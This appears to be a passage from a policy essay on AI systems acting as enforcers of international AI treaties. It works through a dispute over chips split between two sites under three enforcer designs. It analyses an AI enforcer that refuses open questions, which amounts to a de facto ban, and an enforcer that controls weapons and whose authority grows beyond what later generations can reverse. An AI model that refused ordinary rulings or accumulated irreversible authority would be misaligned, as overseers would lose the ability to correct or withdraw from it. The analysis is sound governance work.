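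Suppose a government gains $200 million a year from a treaty, loses $300 million a year to the enforcer's rulings, and would forfeit a $2 billion stake by leaving. Leaving would save it $100 million a year, so it would need 20 years to recover the stake and would probably stay. If new interpretations of the treaty raised the annual cost of the rulings to $1.2 billion, it would recover the stake in two years. The enforcer's authority could therefore grow for a long time with little visible resistance and then collapse suddenly. An adjudicator worried about her job might notice the danger and slow down, but an AI without self-interest would do so only if its instructions or its interpretation of the treaty's purpose gave it a reason to.

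*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges a similar risk with human tribunals. If a tribunal moved too far from what the states had intended, they might withdraw and perhaps make another treaty. As long as states can leave, the threat of withdrawal limits an enforcer's authority.

If an AI enforcer controlled the weapons, later generations might be unable to reverse the growth of its authority. *Freeing Thucydides*, an explicitly speculative post, predicts that small agreements will "ratchet" towards comprehensive ones, because everyone would rather settle the balance of power permanently than leave it open to future challenge. The parties' own requests would produce this growth, as in the demand account. The post also notes that if the AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, those leaders could use the settlement to take everybody else's share.

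### One dispute under three designs

Suppose a company keeps twelve AI chips in one city and twelve in another. Each site trains its own model, and every night the sites exchange text that the models have written and use it for further training. They don't exchange model updates, and the link is far too slow to exceed the treaty's bandwidth limit. A rival government complains that the chips are "networked to perform workloads together" and so form one set, which would be too large under the treaty. The company replies that it has two models and so two workloads.

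An enforcer designed to refuse to decide open questions would say that the text does not settle the matter. The company would then carry on and in practice win, and other companies could copy its arrangement. If the treaty instead required companies to stop until somebody confirmed their work was legal, refusal would amount to a ban. Either way, the drafters would have decided every unclear case in advance by choosing the default, perhaps without realising it.

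If the enforcer refused to rule, the rival government would still want an answer. It might press the company's regulator or act on its own. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the parties take Protective Actions, and it sets deadlines of hours and days in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling first. After a refusal, there would be no ruling to wait for. The government could also return with a question that sounded more factual, such as whether the two sites shared a training process. The enforcer would then have to decide which questions it could answer, and that decision would give it much of the power the drafters had tried to withhold.

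A second design would refer the dispute back to the parties. In the draft treaty, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and an Executive Council decides whether the government broke the agreement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents that act under contracts. A fixed rule determines what an agent may do. The parties can add a second system that checks each proposed action against a broader standard, such as how a good agent would behave. If an action satisfies the rule but not the standard, the system can refer it to a responsible person before the agent acts. Without the second system, a person or court would consider the broader standard only after the agent had acted.

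Checking every action in advance would raise many questions that no court would otherwise have heard, and the pressure would shift to the people who had to answer them, as it did under the French *référé législatif*. If the Executive Council received 600 questions in a year, as in the example with tripled litigation rates, and settled three a week, it would end the year with about 440 unanswered, or nearly three years' work.

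The council would be tempted to approve whatever the enforcer suggested, or to let it rule provisionally. Companies would follow the provisional rulings because they had nothing else to follow. The treaty could keep the council in charge by making these rulings expire after six months unless the council adopted them. But a company might then have to rearrange its network whenever a ruling expired because the council was too busy or divided to decide.

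The third design would decide the company's case without setting a precedent, much as the French Civil Code intended judges to do. The enforcer would announce the winner, give no reasons and ignore the ruling in later cases. The company would get a quick answer, but if copies of the same model decided similar cases as consistently as GPT-5 did in the South Dakota runs, other companies would treat the result as a rule. If law firms could get a copy of the model, they could test thousands of invented disputes on it and sell the results, and only their clients would know the rules.

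The parties could make outcomes less predictable by using a different model for each case. Losers would then have a good reason to try again, and cheap access would let them do so often. A ban on second attempts would help only if the enforcer could tell whether a new dispute was the old one with a few details changed. Courts that follow precedent have to make the same kind of comparison.
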